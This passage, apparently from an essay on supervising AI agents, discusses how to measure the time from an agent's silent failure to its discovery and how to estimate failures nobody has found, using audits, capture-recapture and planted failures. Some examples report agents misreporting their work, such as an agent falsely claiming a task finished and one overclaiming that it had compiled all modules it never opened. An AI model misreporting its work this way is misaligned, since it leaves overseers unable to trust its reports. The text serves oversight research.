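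If failures surface by themselves, the average latency has an upper limit even without checks. With M = 20 hours and no checks, failures that surface after an average of 24 hours would leave the agent in undiscovered failure for 24/(20 + 24), or 55%, of the time. If they surfaced after an average of one hour, the share would be 4.8%, which is within the 5% limit. But customers would then be discovering the failures, and in the delay-time model that is the outcome to prevent.

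The delay time depends on who is looking. Wang gives the example of a car exhaust that falls off because its bracket has corroded. The driver gets almost no warning, because drivers don't normally look under the car, but a mechanic could have spotted the corrosion weeks or months earlier. In the same way, only someone who checks the database would see at once that Advani's airline agent had failed.

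Wang also supports including q in the formula. He writes that the assumption of perfect inspection failed in almost all the case studies that used the delay-time model.

### Damage that grows faster than time

A limit on the share of time an agent spends failing counts every minute of failure as equally bad. That is reasonable for an agent that drafts unusable text, because two hours of failure waste about twice as much work as one. The limit is too lenient if the damage spreads. An agent that enters wrong prices in a database may do little harm in the first few minutes, but the harm grows as other programs copy the prices and people make decisions based on them.

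The average latency is then not enough, because the longest failures do most of the damage. All three check intervals in the illustration have the same mean latency of 63 minutes. With perfect checks every 126 minutes, no failure lasts longer than 126 minutes. With q = 0.5 and a check every 42 minutes, about 5% of failures last more than three hours, because several checks in a row miss them. If damage grows with the square of the latency, the average failure does 44% more damage at q = 0.5 than with perfect checks, and 49% more at q = 0.25 with a check every 18 minutes.

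There may also be only a limited time in which the damage can be undone. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) warns that failures can go undetected until this recoverability window has closed. The paper identifies a particular risk when employees build their own agents, because they may lack access to the logs and permission histories that would show what went wrong.

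Suppose a bank can recall a payment for two hours. The supervisor then needs to know how many failures will go undetected for longer than that, and the average latency hardly matters. Perfect checks every two hours would catch every failure in time. If checks can miss a failure, no interval guarantees timely detection, and the supervisor has to choose an acceptable probability of detecting a failure too late. The table compares the longest check intervals under different limits, in minutes and rounded down, for the same agent with M = 20 hours.

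| Check sensitivity (q) | At most 5% of time in undiscovered failure | Same damage per failure as with perfect checks every 126 minutes, if damage grows with the square of latency | 99% of failures found within two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 126 | 121 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 35 | 17 |
| 0.25 | 18 | 14 | 7 |

With perfect checks, all three limits allow an interval of about two hours. With weak checks, the limits allow very different intervals, and a supervisor who applies the 5% limit to payments with a two-hour window would check less than half as often as necessary. These figures also assume that checks are independent. If some failures escape every check, no interval in the last column is short enough.

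Some damage happens all at once, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file. No check interval is short enough to prevent this. The check has to come before the action, so the agent cannot safely do that part of its work unattended.

### Agents that have finished

Most software agents finish their task and stop. A finished agent cannot perform any worse, but its output can still be wrong, and other people may be relying on it. They are now neglecting the output rather than the agent, and the detection latency keeps growing after the agent has shut down.

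The formula for the share of time in failure no longer fits, because it assumes that an agent is either working or failed. An agent that delivers a series of outputs can leave many mistakes in use at the same time. Wang makes the same distinction between a single component, which can have only one defect at a time in his model, and a complex plant, which can have many. Suppose an agent delivers 20 reports a day and 5% of them, or one a day, are wrong. If people discover the mistakes after an average of ten days, about ten undiscovered wrong reports are in use at any time. Inspecting only the newest report each morning would miss the older ones.

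A natural limit for finished work is the number of wrong outputs that people use before anyone corrects them. A wrong report does no harm until someone acts on it, so the time of first use matters. Similarly, in the model by Lienhardt and colleagues, a hidden failure has no effect until an operational demand arrives, such as excess pressure on a relief valve that no longer opens.

If colleagues first use a report an average of eight hours after delivery, with the same chance of first use in every hour it remains unused, a review two hours after delivery comes too late for 22% of reports. Even a perfect reviewer would let the mistakes in those reports through. A reviewer who catches half of the mistakes they review would let 61% of all mistakes through. Holding every report until after the review would reduce this to 50%, while catching 90% instead of half, without holding reports, would reduce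 it to 30%. With these numbers, improving the review helps more than doing it before colleagues can use the report.

The comparison with relief valves no longer holds once someone uses the agent's output. A demand on a backup device usually ends the latency, because operators find out when a relief valve fails to open. But a manager who bases a budget on a wrong figure from an agent's report may not find out for months, and others may build on the budget in the meantime, so the first use may be only the start of the damage. A review before first use, like the fire-warning test before each flight, avoids this for the mistakes it catches. For the rest, the supervisor has to keep track of who used the output, because correcting the report will not correct the budget.

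## How is the time from failure to discovery measured?

The formula in the previous section predicts detection latency (L) from the check interval and the sensitivity of the checks. Testing that prediction requires recording when each real failure began and when the supervisor recognised it. Engineers define both times in different ways, and a failure that nobody has found has no recognition time.

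### When the clock starts and stops

Suppose an agent updates the prices in an online shop, and the owner accepts errors in up to 1% of them. At 16:00 on Monday, the agent misreads a currency and enters its first wrong price. By 17:00, more than 1% of the prices are wrong. At 18:00, the agent reports that it has finished successfully.

At 9:00 on Tuesday, a sales report with a suspiciously low profit margin arrives in the supervisor's inbox, but she doesn't open it. At 11:00, she looks through the price list and sees nothing wrong. At 10:00 on Wednesday, she reads the report and realises that the prices must be wrong, and at 14:00 she confirms this against the supplier's list. The table gives the latency in hours for each choice of start and end.

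| Clock starts | First available signal | First human look | Recognition | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wrong action | 17 | 19 | 42 | 46 |
| Threshold crossed | 16 | 18 | 41 | 45 |
| False claim of completion | 15 | 17 | 40 | 44 |

The same failure took either 15 or 46 hours to discover, depending on which start and end points are used. The choice of end point matters more here, but the choice of start point would matter more for an agent that works for three weeks before it reports completion.

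L runs from the first wrong action to recognition, so it is 42 hours. Harm can begin with the first wrong action, and the supervisor can't respond until she recognises the failure. Agents often make a mistake and then fix it, so L should start only at a mistake that the agent leaves uncorrected. If the agent fails to do something, L should start when the action was due. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a daily analysis job that never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. It left no log, so there was no wrong action to measure from.

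Researchers can't observe recognition directly, so they usually have to infer it from the first action that makes sense only if the person knows about the failure, such as stopping the agent. The other times are still worth recording. The supervisor looked at the prices after 19 hours but took another 23 to recognise the failure. Without the time of that first look, the obvious advice would be to check more often, even though a better check would have saved more than half of the delay.

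Published figures often cover a shorter period. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, a guide for engineers who keep large online services running, measures from the start of the impact until the incident is visible to an operator. By that definition, detection in the example happens when the sales report arrives, and the 25 hours it lay unread don't count. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) measures only from when data reaches the detection software, and notes that the operator also has to wait for the data to get there. *Run-time Failure Detection via Non-intrusive Event Analysis* (2023) measures from the start of the test workload, so each latency includes time before anything had failed. Its figures are still suitable for comparing detectors, one of which was about 114 seconds faster than another on average.

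#### Wall-clock time and working time

If the supervisor works from 9:00 to 17:00, only ten of the 42 hours were working hours. If the same failure had begun at 16:00 on a Friday and she had recognised it at 10:00 on Monday, it would have lasted 66 hours, only two of them working hours.

Wall-clock time is the better measure of harm, because customers keep buying at the wrong prices overnight. Working time is better for judging how quickly the supervisor noticed, because it leaves out the hours when she couldn't have. A large gap between the two suggests that the company needs someone on duty at night, or that the agent should not run then. If she was also supervising ten other agents, working time overstates how long she could have watched this one, so a study of attention should also record how long she spent on it.

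### Reconstructing a failure from its logs

One way to measure latency is to work backwards from the moment someone discovers a failure. Wu did this for 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant agent with about 40 scheduled jobs. Each investigation had to produce a timeline, to the minute where the logs allowed, and identify what triggered the failure, what spread it and what hid it. The failures had stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days.

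This design captures real failures under normal supervision, and it can show why nobody noticed them. But the start time is only as accurate as the evidence for it. During Wu's 60-day failure, the operating system was blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output, and the software recorded this as normal. In other cases, an investigator may know only that a database was correct in Monday's backup and wrong in Thursday's. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) advises against using the midpoint of such an interval, because this can bias the estimate, and recommends methods that keep the whole interval in the analysis.

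Hindsight may also lead an investigator to date the first available signal too early, because a message that looked routine at the time can seem like an obvious warning to someone who knows the outcome. Reconstruction cannot include failures that nobody has discovered, and Wu's sample includes only failures with a completed investigation.

### Planting failures and timing their discovery

The other design is to cause a failure on purpose, so that its start time is known exactly, and time how long people take to notice it. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), scripts imitated intruders in cloud storage by listing, copying or deleting files, in one case after a 20-minute pause. The researchers used the scripts' own record as the ground truth, so they could also tell when the cloud provider's log had missed something. The system delivered a report four to five minutes after the first logged event.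 This figure covers only the software's delay, because timing ended before anyone had read the report.

Measuring how long people take to notice a failure is closer to what a supervisor of agents needs. The security firm Mandiant, in a report discussed below, advises companies to have a "red team" imitate real attackers and to measure how long the security staff take to detect and respond. A company could similarly put a wrong figure in an agent's report, or have a test agent say it issued a refund when it didn't, and measure how long the supervisors take to notice.

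A major advantage of planted failures is that the ones nobody finds stay in the data. Suppose an experimenter plants 20 failures on the same day and the supervisors find 14 within two weeks. The other six would have taken more than two weeks to find, but the experimenter doesn't know how much more. Statisticians call this right censoring, and standard survival methods such as the Kaplan–Meier curve handle it well, even if the failures were planted on different days. Dropping the six because they have no discovery time would bias the average downwards.

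Planting a problem can also expose a check that does nothing. Wu's rule was to test every automatic check by deliberately introducing the problem it was supposed to catch. One such test failed to set off an alarm, which led to the discovery that 67 checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time.

People can plant only the failures they think of. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that 12 involved a kind of problem that the system's audit had never covered. If the people who designed the audit had also designed the planted failures, they would probably have missed those problems too. Supervisors who know about the experiment may look harder than usual, and an experimenter in a live system has to avoid planting failures that would do serious harm. Planted failures also can't be used to estimate how often each kind occurs naturally. It makes sense to use logs to identify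 which kinds of failure occur and planted failures to measure how long each kind takes to find.

### The failures missing from the list

Most companies will have only a list of the failures that people have found, without a controlled experiment or a complete log. Averaging the latencies on that list underestimates the true average, sometimes by half or more.

Suppose a company's agents produce ten silent failures a week for eight weeks. The time to discovery is exponentially distributed with a mean of four weeks, so an undiscovered failure has the same chance of being discovered each day, however old it is. At the end of the eight weeks, a failure that began a weeks ago is on the list of discovered failures with probability 1 − e^(−a/4). That is 86% for a failure from the first day and 22% for one that is a week old. The average over ages from zero to eight weeks is 57%, so the list contains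 about 45 of the 80 failures.

The 45 failures on the list have an average latency of 1.9 weeks, less than half the true mean. The 35 missing failures are mostly ones that take longer to discover, because a recent failure can be on the list only if someone found it quickly.

The list also creates false trends, even though supervision stayed the same throughout. Listed failures that began in week 1 took an average of 2.6 weeks to find, while those that began in week 8 took about two days. A manager who plots latency by the week failures began will conclude that supervision has improved greatly. If the manager plots it by the week of discovery instead, the average rises from two days to 2.6 weeks, because there were no old failures to find in week 1.

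Epidemiologists face this problem early in an outbreak, when they see only the patients whose symptoms have already appeared. Charniga and colleagues cite a COVID-19 estimate in which correcting for this bias raised the average time from infection to symptoms from 3.49 to 4.69 days. The correction also raised the implied quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 to 14 days. The same paper cites a finding that the bias can cut the estimated average by up to half when an epidemic is growing fast and delays are long. A company that adds agents every week faces a similar bias because more of its failures are recent.

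#### Why a standard survival curve misleads

This bias comes from right truncation, where a case enters the data only if its final event has already happened. The experimenter knew that six of the planted failures remained and could include them as censored, but nobody knows about the 35 missing from the company's list. Right truncation is easy to confuse with right censoring. Wu describes the latencies in that study as right-censored, although the data contained no failures that were still silent.

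A Kaplan–Meier curve drawn from only the 45 discovered failures has no censored cases to adjust for. It would show 88% of failures found within four weeks and all of them within eight, but the true figures are 63% and 86%.

#### What reverse-time methods recover

*Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) reviews ways to correct for truncation. One is to run the Kaplan–Meier method backwards, starting from the longest delays. *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* credits this approach to Lagakos and colleagues, who applied it to people who developed AIDS after a contaminated blood transfusion.

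A small example shows how it works. An invented company reviews its list of discovered failures at the end of March:

| Failure began in | Found in the same month | Found one month later | Found two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| February | 20 | 10 | Too early to know |
| March | 20 | Too early to know | Too early to know |

People found 60 of the 90 failures on the list (67%) in the same month the failures began. That percentage overstates how quickly failures are found, because failures that began in March could be on the list only if they were found quickly.

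For each length of delay, the reverse-time method compares only failures old enough to have shown it. Only January's failures could show a delay of two months, and 30 of those 40 (75%) were found sooner. Failures from both January and February could show a delay of one month. Of their 60 failures found within a month, 40 (two thirds) were found in the month they occurred. Multiplying the two shares gives the estimated share of all failures found in the month they occurred, 0.75 × 2/3 = 50%, which matches January's full record of 20 out of 40.

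The method assumes that the latency does not depend on when the failure began, so a new alarm introduced in February would violate this assumption. The estimate for the longest delay depends only on the oldest failures. If there are few of them, Seaman and colleagues recommend estimating the distribution over a shorter range of delays.

For the company with 80 failures, the method would recover the shape of the distribution up to eight weeks, apart from chance variation. Of the failures that take no more than eight weeks to find, 73% take no more than four, and the mean is 2.7 weeks. This is closer than 1.9 to the true mean of four weeks, but it is still too low because 14% of all failures take longer than eight weeks.

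#### What stays unknown

No analysis of the list alone can recover that 14%. Suppose the company in the table had another 40 failures every month, each taking at least six months to discover. The table would look the same, but the share found in the same month would be 25% instead of 50%. Seaman and colleagues show that, without further information or assumptions, the proportion of delays longer than the observation period could be almost anything.

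One way round this is to assume a mathematical form for the whole distribution, such as the exponential, and fit it with a correction for truncation. In *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014) used simulated data to compare this method with a naive fit that ignores truncation. When delays were exponential with a true mean of 20 time units, and the observation period was long enough to cover 80% of them, the naive fit implied a mean of about eight, while the corrected fit had almost no bias. When the period covered only 25% of delays, the corrected fit overestimated the rate of onset by 60% on average in samples of 100, and the fitting failed in 224 of 1,000 runs.

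They then analysed 64 French cases of lymphoma after treatment with a class of anti-inflammatory drugs. The corrected and naive estimates of the average delay differed by at least 58 weeks.

These simulations used the right mathematical form for the distribution of delays, but a company doesn't know the right form for its agents. A good fit to the first eight weeks doesn't confirm that the chosen form is right, because it doesn't test the form beyond that point. Seaman and colleagues warn in particular about distributions with two humps, where most delays are short and some are very long. A mixture of easy and hard failures, like the one in the previous section, could easily produce such a distribution.

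A company can also limit the measurement to failures that began in a set period, then wait for more of them to be found. If it takes only the failures that began in the first eight weeks and keeps looking until week 20, it will find about 78 of the 80, with an average latency of 3.7 weeks. Waiting does not help with failures that nobody will ever find, and estimating their number requires other methods.

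### Why one average is not enough

Even a complete list of failures can be misleading if it mixes obvious failures with silent ones. Suppose that out of 100 failures, 64 produce an error message and are noticed in five minutes, and 36 are silent and go unnoticed for two days. The median latency is five minutes, which hides the two-day delays. The mean is about 17 hours, which isn't close to the latency of any of the failures.

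The mean and median can both change when the mix of failures changes, even if each kind takes as long to find as before. If the agents produce 80 announced failures and 20 silent ones the next month, the mean falls to under ten hours, although a silent failure still takes two days to find. If the share of silent failures rises from 49% to 51%, the median jumps from five minutes to two days. Davidovič uses simulations in the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE* to argue that average times for handling incidents are poorly suited to making decisions and tracking trends.

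A company should report announced and silent failures separately, giving the number of failures and several percentiles for each, such as the 50th, 90th and 95th. It should classify each failure by whether it sent a signal, regardless of how quickly someone noticed. Otherwise a failure whose error message went unread for two days would count as silent, and announced failures would look fast by definition. With only 36 silent failures, the 95th percentile depends on the slowest two or so, which is why the count should appear next to it.

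The report should also state who or what discovered each failure. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), based on incidents at Microsoft, separates incidents detected by customers or engineers from those detected by automatic monitors. I would also separate customers from engineers, since a failure discovered by a customer has already reached them.

Readers of any list of discovered failures need to know how the start and end of the delay were defined and how long the observation period was. Charniga and colleagues recommend publishing estimates with and without the correction for truncation. They also recommend showing how the number of cases changed over time, which for a company would be the number of failures per week. Percentiles from a reverse-time analysis apply only to failures found within the observation period, and the company should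 label them that way.

### Dwell time, a precedent from computer security

Security companies have for years published a similar measure called dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a computer system before someone detects them. As with a silent failure, the victim usually sees nothing wrong, and investigators have to work out afterwards when the intrusion began. The best-known figures come from Google's Mandiant. According to SecurityWeek, its global median fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024.

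Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers investigations in 2025, puts the median at 14 days. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long-term espionage and North Koreans hired as IT workers under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median of 122 days. The share of intrusions that victims discovered within a week fell slightly, while more took between a week and six months.

A change in the mix of cases can thus move the median even if defenders are as fast as before. Ransomware has the opposite effect to espionage, because attackers who want a ransom have to reveal themselves. They told the victim about the intrusion in 44% of ransomware cases, compared with 14% of all cases. A year with a lot of ransomware will tend to have a short median dwell time, which is weak evidence of how well companies detect intruders who want to stay hidden.

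The time to discovery also depends heavily on who finds the intrusion. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases and heard from an outside organisation in 34%. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that intrusions discovered internally had lasted about nine days, while those reported from outside had lasted a median of 25 days, up from 11 the year before. That 14-day rise is much larger than the overall rise of three days.

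Mandiant groups cases by the year they were investigated, so its figures leave out any intrusion that began in 2025 and is still undetected. When that intrusion is found, it will add a long dwell time to a later year's figures. The median could therefore rise if companies got better at finding old intrusions. Similarly, a company's average detection latency could rise when it starts auditing its agents' old work, so a manager who rewards low average latency would discourage the audit.

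Investigators sometimes cannot determine when an intrusion began. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business (Kutscher, 2026), notes that intruders using a tool called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days, while many companies keep their logs for only 90. An investigator who took the oldest suspicious log entry as the start would record less than a quarter of the true dwell time. Companies that run agents should keep logs for longer than the longest time they take to discover a failure. They also need backups or change records from the systems the agent worked on, because the agent's own log may contain only its claim that everything went well.

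## How can failures that nobody has found be counted?

A company cannot tell from its list of discovered failures how many it has missed. It needs extra information, such as a thorough check of randomly chosen outputs, a second reviewer, or failures it planted itself. Two other methods use what the company knows about how long failures take to discover. All five methods produce estimates, and each relies on an assumption that tends not to hold for silent failures. Numbers below without a named source are invented.

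### Auditing a random sample

The most direct method is to choose outputs at random and verify each one fully. For Advani's airline agent, that means looking up the refund in the database instead of rereading the agent's message. The choice has to be random because supervisors who pick outputs that look suspicious will miss the silent failures.

Even if a company audits 60 of an agent's outputs and finds no failures, the failure rate may be well above zero. If 4.9% of all outputs were wrong, the company would have a 5% chance of drawing 60 correct ones in a row, so 4.9% is the 95% upper bound. When an audit finds no failures, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of outputs audited, or 5% here. If the agent has delivered 1,000 outputs, nearly 50 could be wrong. Lowering the bound to 1% requires auditing about 300 outputs without finding a failure.

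The calculation assumes that an audit reveals every failure in the outputs it covers. If its sensitivity (q) is only 0.5, the 4.9% bound applies only to failures the audit can reveal, and the bound for all failures is 4.9%/0.5, or about 10%. With q = 0.25, the bound for all failures is about 19%. The same correction applies when the audit finds failures, so three found with q = 0.5 suggest the sample contained six.

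To measure q, the company needs outputs whose correctness it already knows. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested AI auditors this way on short programs written by another AI model. Every program had passed the tests the auditor could see, and hidden tests determined which were defective. Over eight readings, the main auditor flagged 30% of the 110 defective programs and 16% of the 150 correct ones.

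With rates like these, the number of flags is a very poor measure of the number of failures. The auditor would flag 16% of outputs if none were wrong and 17.4% if one in ten were wrong, a difference of less than one flag in a sample of 60. A person can check each flag and discard the false alarms, but this won't find the 70% of failures that the auditor missed.

### Comparing two reviewers

If the company doesn't know q, it can estimate q from the overlap between two reviewers' findings. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues explain how to apply the method to software by treating each inspector's list of defects as one catch.

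Suppose two people separately review the same outputs. The first finds 20 failures and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's failures, so her sensitivity is probably about 0.5. If her 15 are half of all the failures, there are 30. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ failures with m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Together the reviewers found 25 different failures, which leaves an estimated five unseen. The formula can be biased when the counts are small. Chapman's version corrects for this by adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result, which gives an estimated total of 29.5 failures here. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects and found Chapman's version the most suitable of six for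 a pair of inspectors.

The reviewers have to record which failures they each found, not just how many, so that they can count the ones they found in common. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) gives a method for when nobody has recorded this overlap, but notes that knowing it should make the estimate more precise.

Both reviewers must also look at the same set of failures, so nobody should fix anything between the two reviews. Every reported failure must be real, because two reviewers rarely raise the same false alarm, and unmatched reports inflate the estimate. In *PROBE* (2026), a test of how well coding agents find bugs in 20 software projects, an AI agent and a person each checked the same 100 entries in the list of known bugs for mistakes. The agent rejected 17 and the person 12, with six in common. Capture-recapture would put the number of bad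 entries at 34, but some of the rejections were probably wrong, which may have inflated that estimate.

### When reviewers miss the same failures

Capture-recapture also assumes that a failure the first reviewer missed is no harder for the second reviewer to find than any other. This is often false for silent failures, and the estimate is then too low.

El Emam and Laitenberger express the assumption as an odds ratio of 1. In the example, the second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20 failures and missed 10, so her odds of finding one were even. The formula assumes that her odds were also even for the failures the first reviewer missed. She found five of those, so under this assumption she missed another five. If her odds were three times as high for the first reviewer's failures as for the others, she missed 15 of the others, and if they were five times as high, she missed 25. The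 reviewers cannot work out the ratio from their lists, because it depends on how many failures they both missed.

Reviewers can miss the same failures even if they never talk to each other, because some failures are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 40 failures, and each of two reviewers has a 0.9 probability of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 0.1 probability of finding each of the 20 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 20 failures, 16.4 of which the other also finds, so together they find 23.6. The formula gives a total of 24.4, which implies that they missed less than one failure, when they actually missed 16.4.

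Some failures may have no chance of discovery. Suppose that, besides the 30 failures in the first example, there are 30 more in which the agent reports success and both reviewers believe it. The reviewers still find 20 and 15, with 10 in common, and still estimate that five are unseen, when the true number is 35. A third reviewer who reads the same report would not help.

#### Evidence from AI reviewers

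Something similar happened when AI agents repaired insecure code. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports 170 confirmed cases in which a repair passed the available tests but was still insecure. In one, the planning agent left out a restriction on which files a user could open, and the coding agent followed the plan. A third agent reviewed the code for functional completeness but not for secure handling of file paths, and approved it. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is now quite old, but a newer model could miss the same flaw if it checked only whether the code was complete.

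Other researchers have measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they were about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

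The next table applies these correlations to capture-recapture. It assumes 100 failures and two reviewers who each find 50.

| Correlation | Found by at least one reviewer | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.21 | 70 | 13 | 30 |
| 0.39 | 65 | 7 | 35 |

As the correlation gets stronger, both reviewers miss more of the same failures, but the formula's estimate of how many they both missed gets smaller. The table is only illustrative, because the two studies counted all of the judges' errors, including false alarms, and the judges were not reviewing agents' work.

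Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more strongly between models from the same developer, which favours mixing developers, but also between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges they tested, including judges from different providers. Adding a different type of judge may not be enough either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge that was not a language model.

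*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It examines a software team's records of code reviews by two to four AI models at a time. Of 154 confirmed defects, 87 were found by only one model and 43 by exactly two, which suggests that the models had different blind spots. In the code that both GPT-5.5 and Kimi k2.6 reviewed, 27 defects were found by both and 49 by only one. Capture-recapture would estimate that both missed at most 22 more, however the 49 divide between them. But this estimate again assumes independence, and Stone notes that the records don't include defects that every model missed, so the low overlap among recorded defects is weak evidence about the ones nobody found.

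Dong's study avoids this problem because the hidden tests identified the defective programs regardless of what the auditors found. A single reading by the main auditor caught 10.7% of them. If each reading had the same independent chance of catching each defect, eight readings would have caught about 60%. The eight readings actually caught 30%, because the auditor kept missing the same defects. Forty readings by models from six families still left 32 of the 110 defective programs unflagged.

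Dong had two AI models review the 57 programs that the first three families had missed. Both models concluded that for 44 of the programs, the written specification did not settle what the program should do in the case where it failed. One of the two models had also run the experiments, and Dong did this analysis after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation. If it is right, most of the shared misses came from the specification, and a better model reading the same text might have missed them too.

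#### Giving reviewers different evidence

Two reviewers are more likely to miss different failures if they look at different evidence. One could read the agent's report while the other compares the database before and after the agent's work, without seeing the report.

Another of Dong's experiments can test this because it used 140 data items with deliberately inserted faults. A program that checked the data against its documentation flagged 92 of them, and an AI auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, so both flagged 45. Capture-recapture gives a total of 92 × 65/45, or about 133, which is close to 140. The estimate is still too low, since it gives 21 unseen faults instead of the actual 28, but it is much better than those in the table.

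Capture-recapture can badly undercount failures when the two checks are of the same kind. Dong also tested a check that traces every number in a scientific report to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that were inconsistent with their data, but none of the 25 whose numbers were wrong in the same way in the report, the results file and the log. Two checks like this would flag the same 49 reports, so capture-recapture would estimate zero unseen failures even though both had missed the other 25. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

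#### More reviewers and better models

Software engineers have tried to estimate the number of undiscovered defects since at least 1992, when Eick and colleagues applied capture-recapture to inspections of software designs. They didn't know the true number of defects, so they could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. Briand and colleagues later compared estimates with known totals, using requirements documents that professionals at NASA had inspected. The estimates were usually too low. With three inspectors, the best model was typically off by more than 27%, and the researchers advise against using any of the models with fewer than four inspectors.

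With four or five inspectors, the recommended model is one that lets some defects be harder to find than others. Its typical error was between 5% and 16%. But for some of the documents, the "known" total consisted of defects that people had found later in development. If some defects were never found, the estimates were even further below the true total.

One option is to correct the estimate by its usual error. Briand and the same co-authors tried this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000), using errors from earlier inspections, but found theoretical limitations that their data then confirmed. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had more success in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* with a correction that sorts defects into groups and adds a factor based on experience. In *Estimating the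 number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006), Chun builds the correlation between inspectors into the estimate, which did better than the traditional models in a numerical analysis.

None of these corrections can account for a type of failure that every reviewer is certain to miss, so a capture-recapture estimate of silent failures is best treated as a minimum. It can still help reviewers decide whether to look again. If two reviewers of an agent's work estimate that 50 failures remain unseen, they have reason to look again whether the true number is 50 or 100. A low estimate doesn't justify stopping, because it may leave out failures that both reviewers were certain to miss.

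### Planting failures

Planting failures can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a company hides ten failures among its agents' outputs and asks reviewers to find all the failures. They find six of the ten, along with 12 real failures. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, the 12 are about 60% of the real failures, so there are about 20 in total and about eight still to be found. Briand and colleagues credit the idea to Mills, who proposed it for software testing in 1972.

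Ten planted failures are too few for a precise estimate. Reviewers who find six of ten could have a true sensitivity from 26% to 88% (a 95% confidence interval), which would put the number of real failures between 14 and 46. If they found 60 of 100, the estimate would narrow to 17 to 24 real failures.

Planting more failures does not correct the estimate if the planted ones are easier to find than real ones. Musa and colleagues, cited by Briand and colleagues, argued that they usually are, because realistic defects are hard to invent. Suppose reviewers find 60% of the planted failures but only 30% of the real ones. If they find 12 real failures, they will estimate that there are 20 in total and eight are unseen, when there are actually 40 and 28 are unseen.

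An imitation of a silent failure has to include the agent's report, because a wrong total typed into a spreadsheet may be harder to notice when the agent explains it confidently. A company could make its planted failures more realistic by copying real ones that took months to discover, but these would still represent only failures that somebody eventually noticed.

The same test works on AI reviewers. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reviewed a payment system and reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the agent had never opened 85 of them and found only two of the four planted defects.

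People can plant only the kinds of failure they know about, so it helps to estimate how often new kinds appear. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, does this using the number of kinds that testers have seen exactly once. If 100 test sessions produced five such kinds, the chance that the next session will produce a new kind is about 5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that holds no matter when testers stop. Neither method accounts for failures that testers mistake for successes.

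### Correcting for failures not yet discovered

A company that knows how long discovery usually takes can estimate how many recent failures it hasn't found yet. Insurers do this for accidents that nobody has claimed for yet, and epidemiologists do it for infections that doctors haven't reported yet. They estimate the total number of recent cases by dividing the number reported so far by the probability that a case of that age would have been reported by now.

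The company in the previous section that had failures from January to March can use its own estimates of that probability. It estimated 50% in the month a failure begins, 75% by the end of the next month and 100% by the end of the month after that.

| Failure began in | Found by end of March | Probability of discovery by then | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| February | 30 | 75% | 40 |
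| March | 20 | 50% | 40 |

The estimated total is 120 and the company has found 90, so about 30 remain undiscovered.

The estimate is least certain for the newest failures. If people find only a tenth of failures in the first week, two lucky finds add 20 to the estimate. The method also overestimates failures when discovery speeds up. If a new alarm had doubled the number found in March to 40, dividing by the old 50% probability of discovery would give an estimate of 80, and faster discovery would look like a surge in failures.

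For silent failures, the main problem is the 100% in the table, which leaves out any failures that take longer than two months to discover. If the company also had the 40 slow failures a month imagined in the previous section, 150 failures from these three months would be undiscovered instead of 30.

*PROBE* uses a related calculation to look further ahead. It lists 2,457 bugs that were already in the software on a chosen date and that the maintainers later fixed. From the rate of fixes over time, it estimates that maintainers will have fixed between 5,200 and 5,900 such bugs within five years, and between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten. The ten-year range is wider because that estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve of fixes over time. Both estimates exclude bugs that nobody ever fixes.

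### Multiplying arrivals by latency

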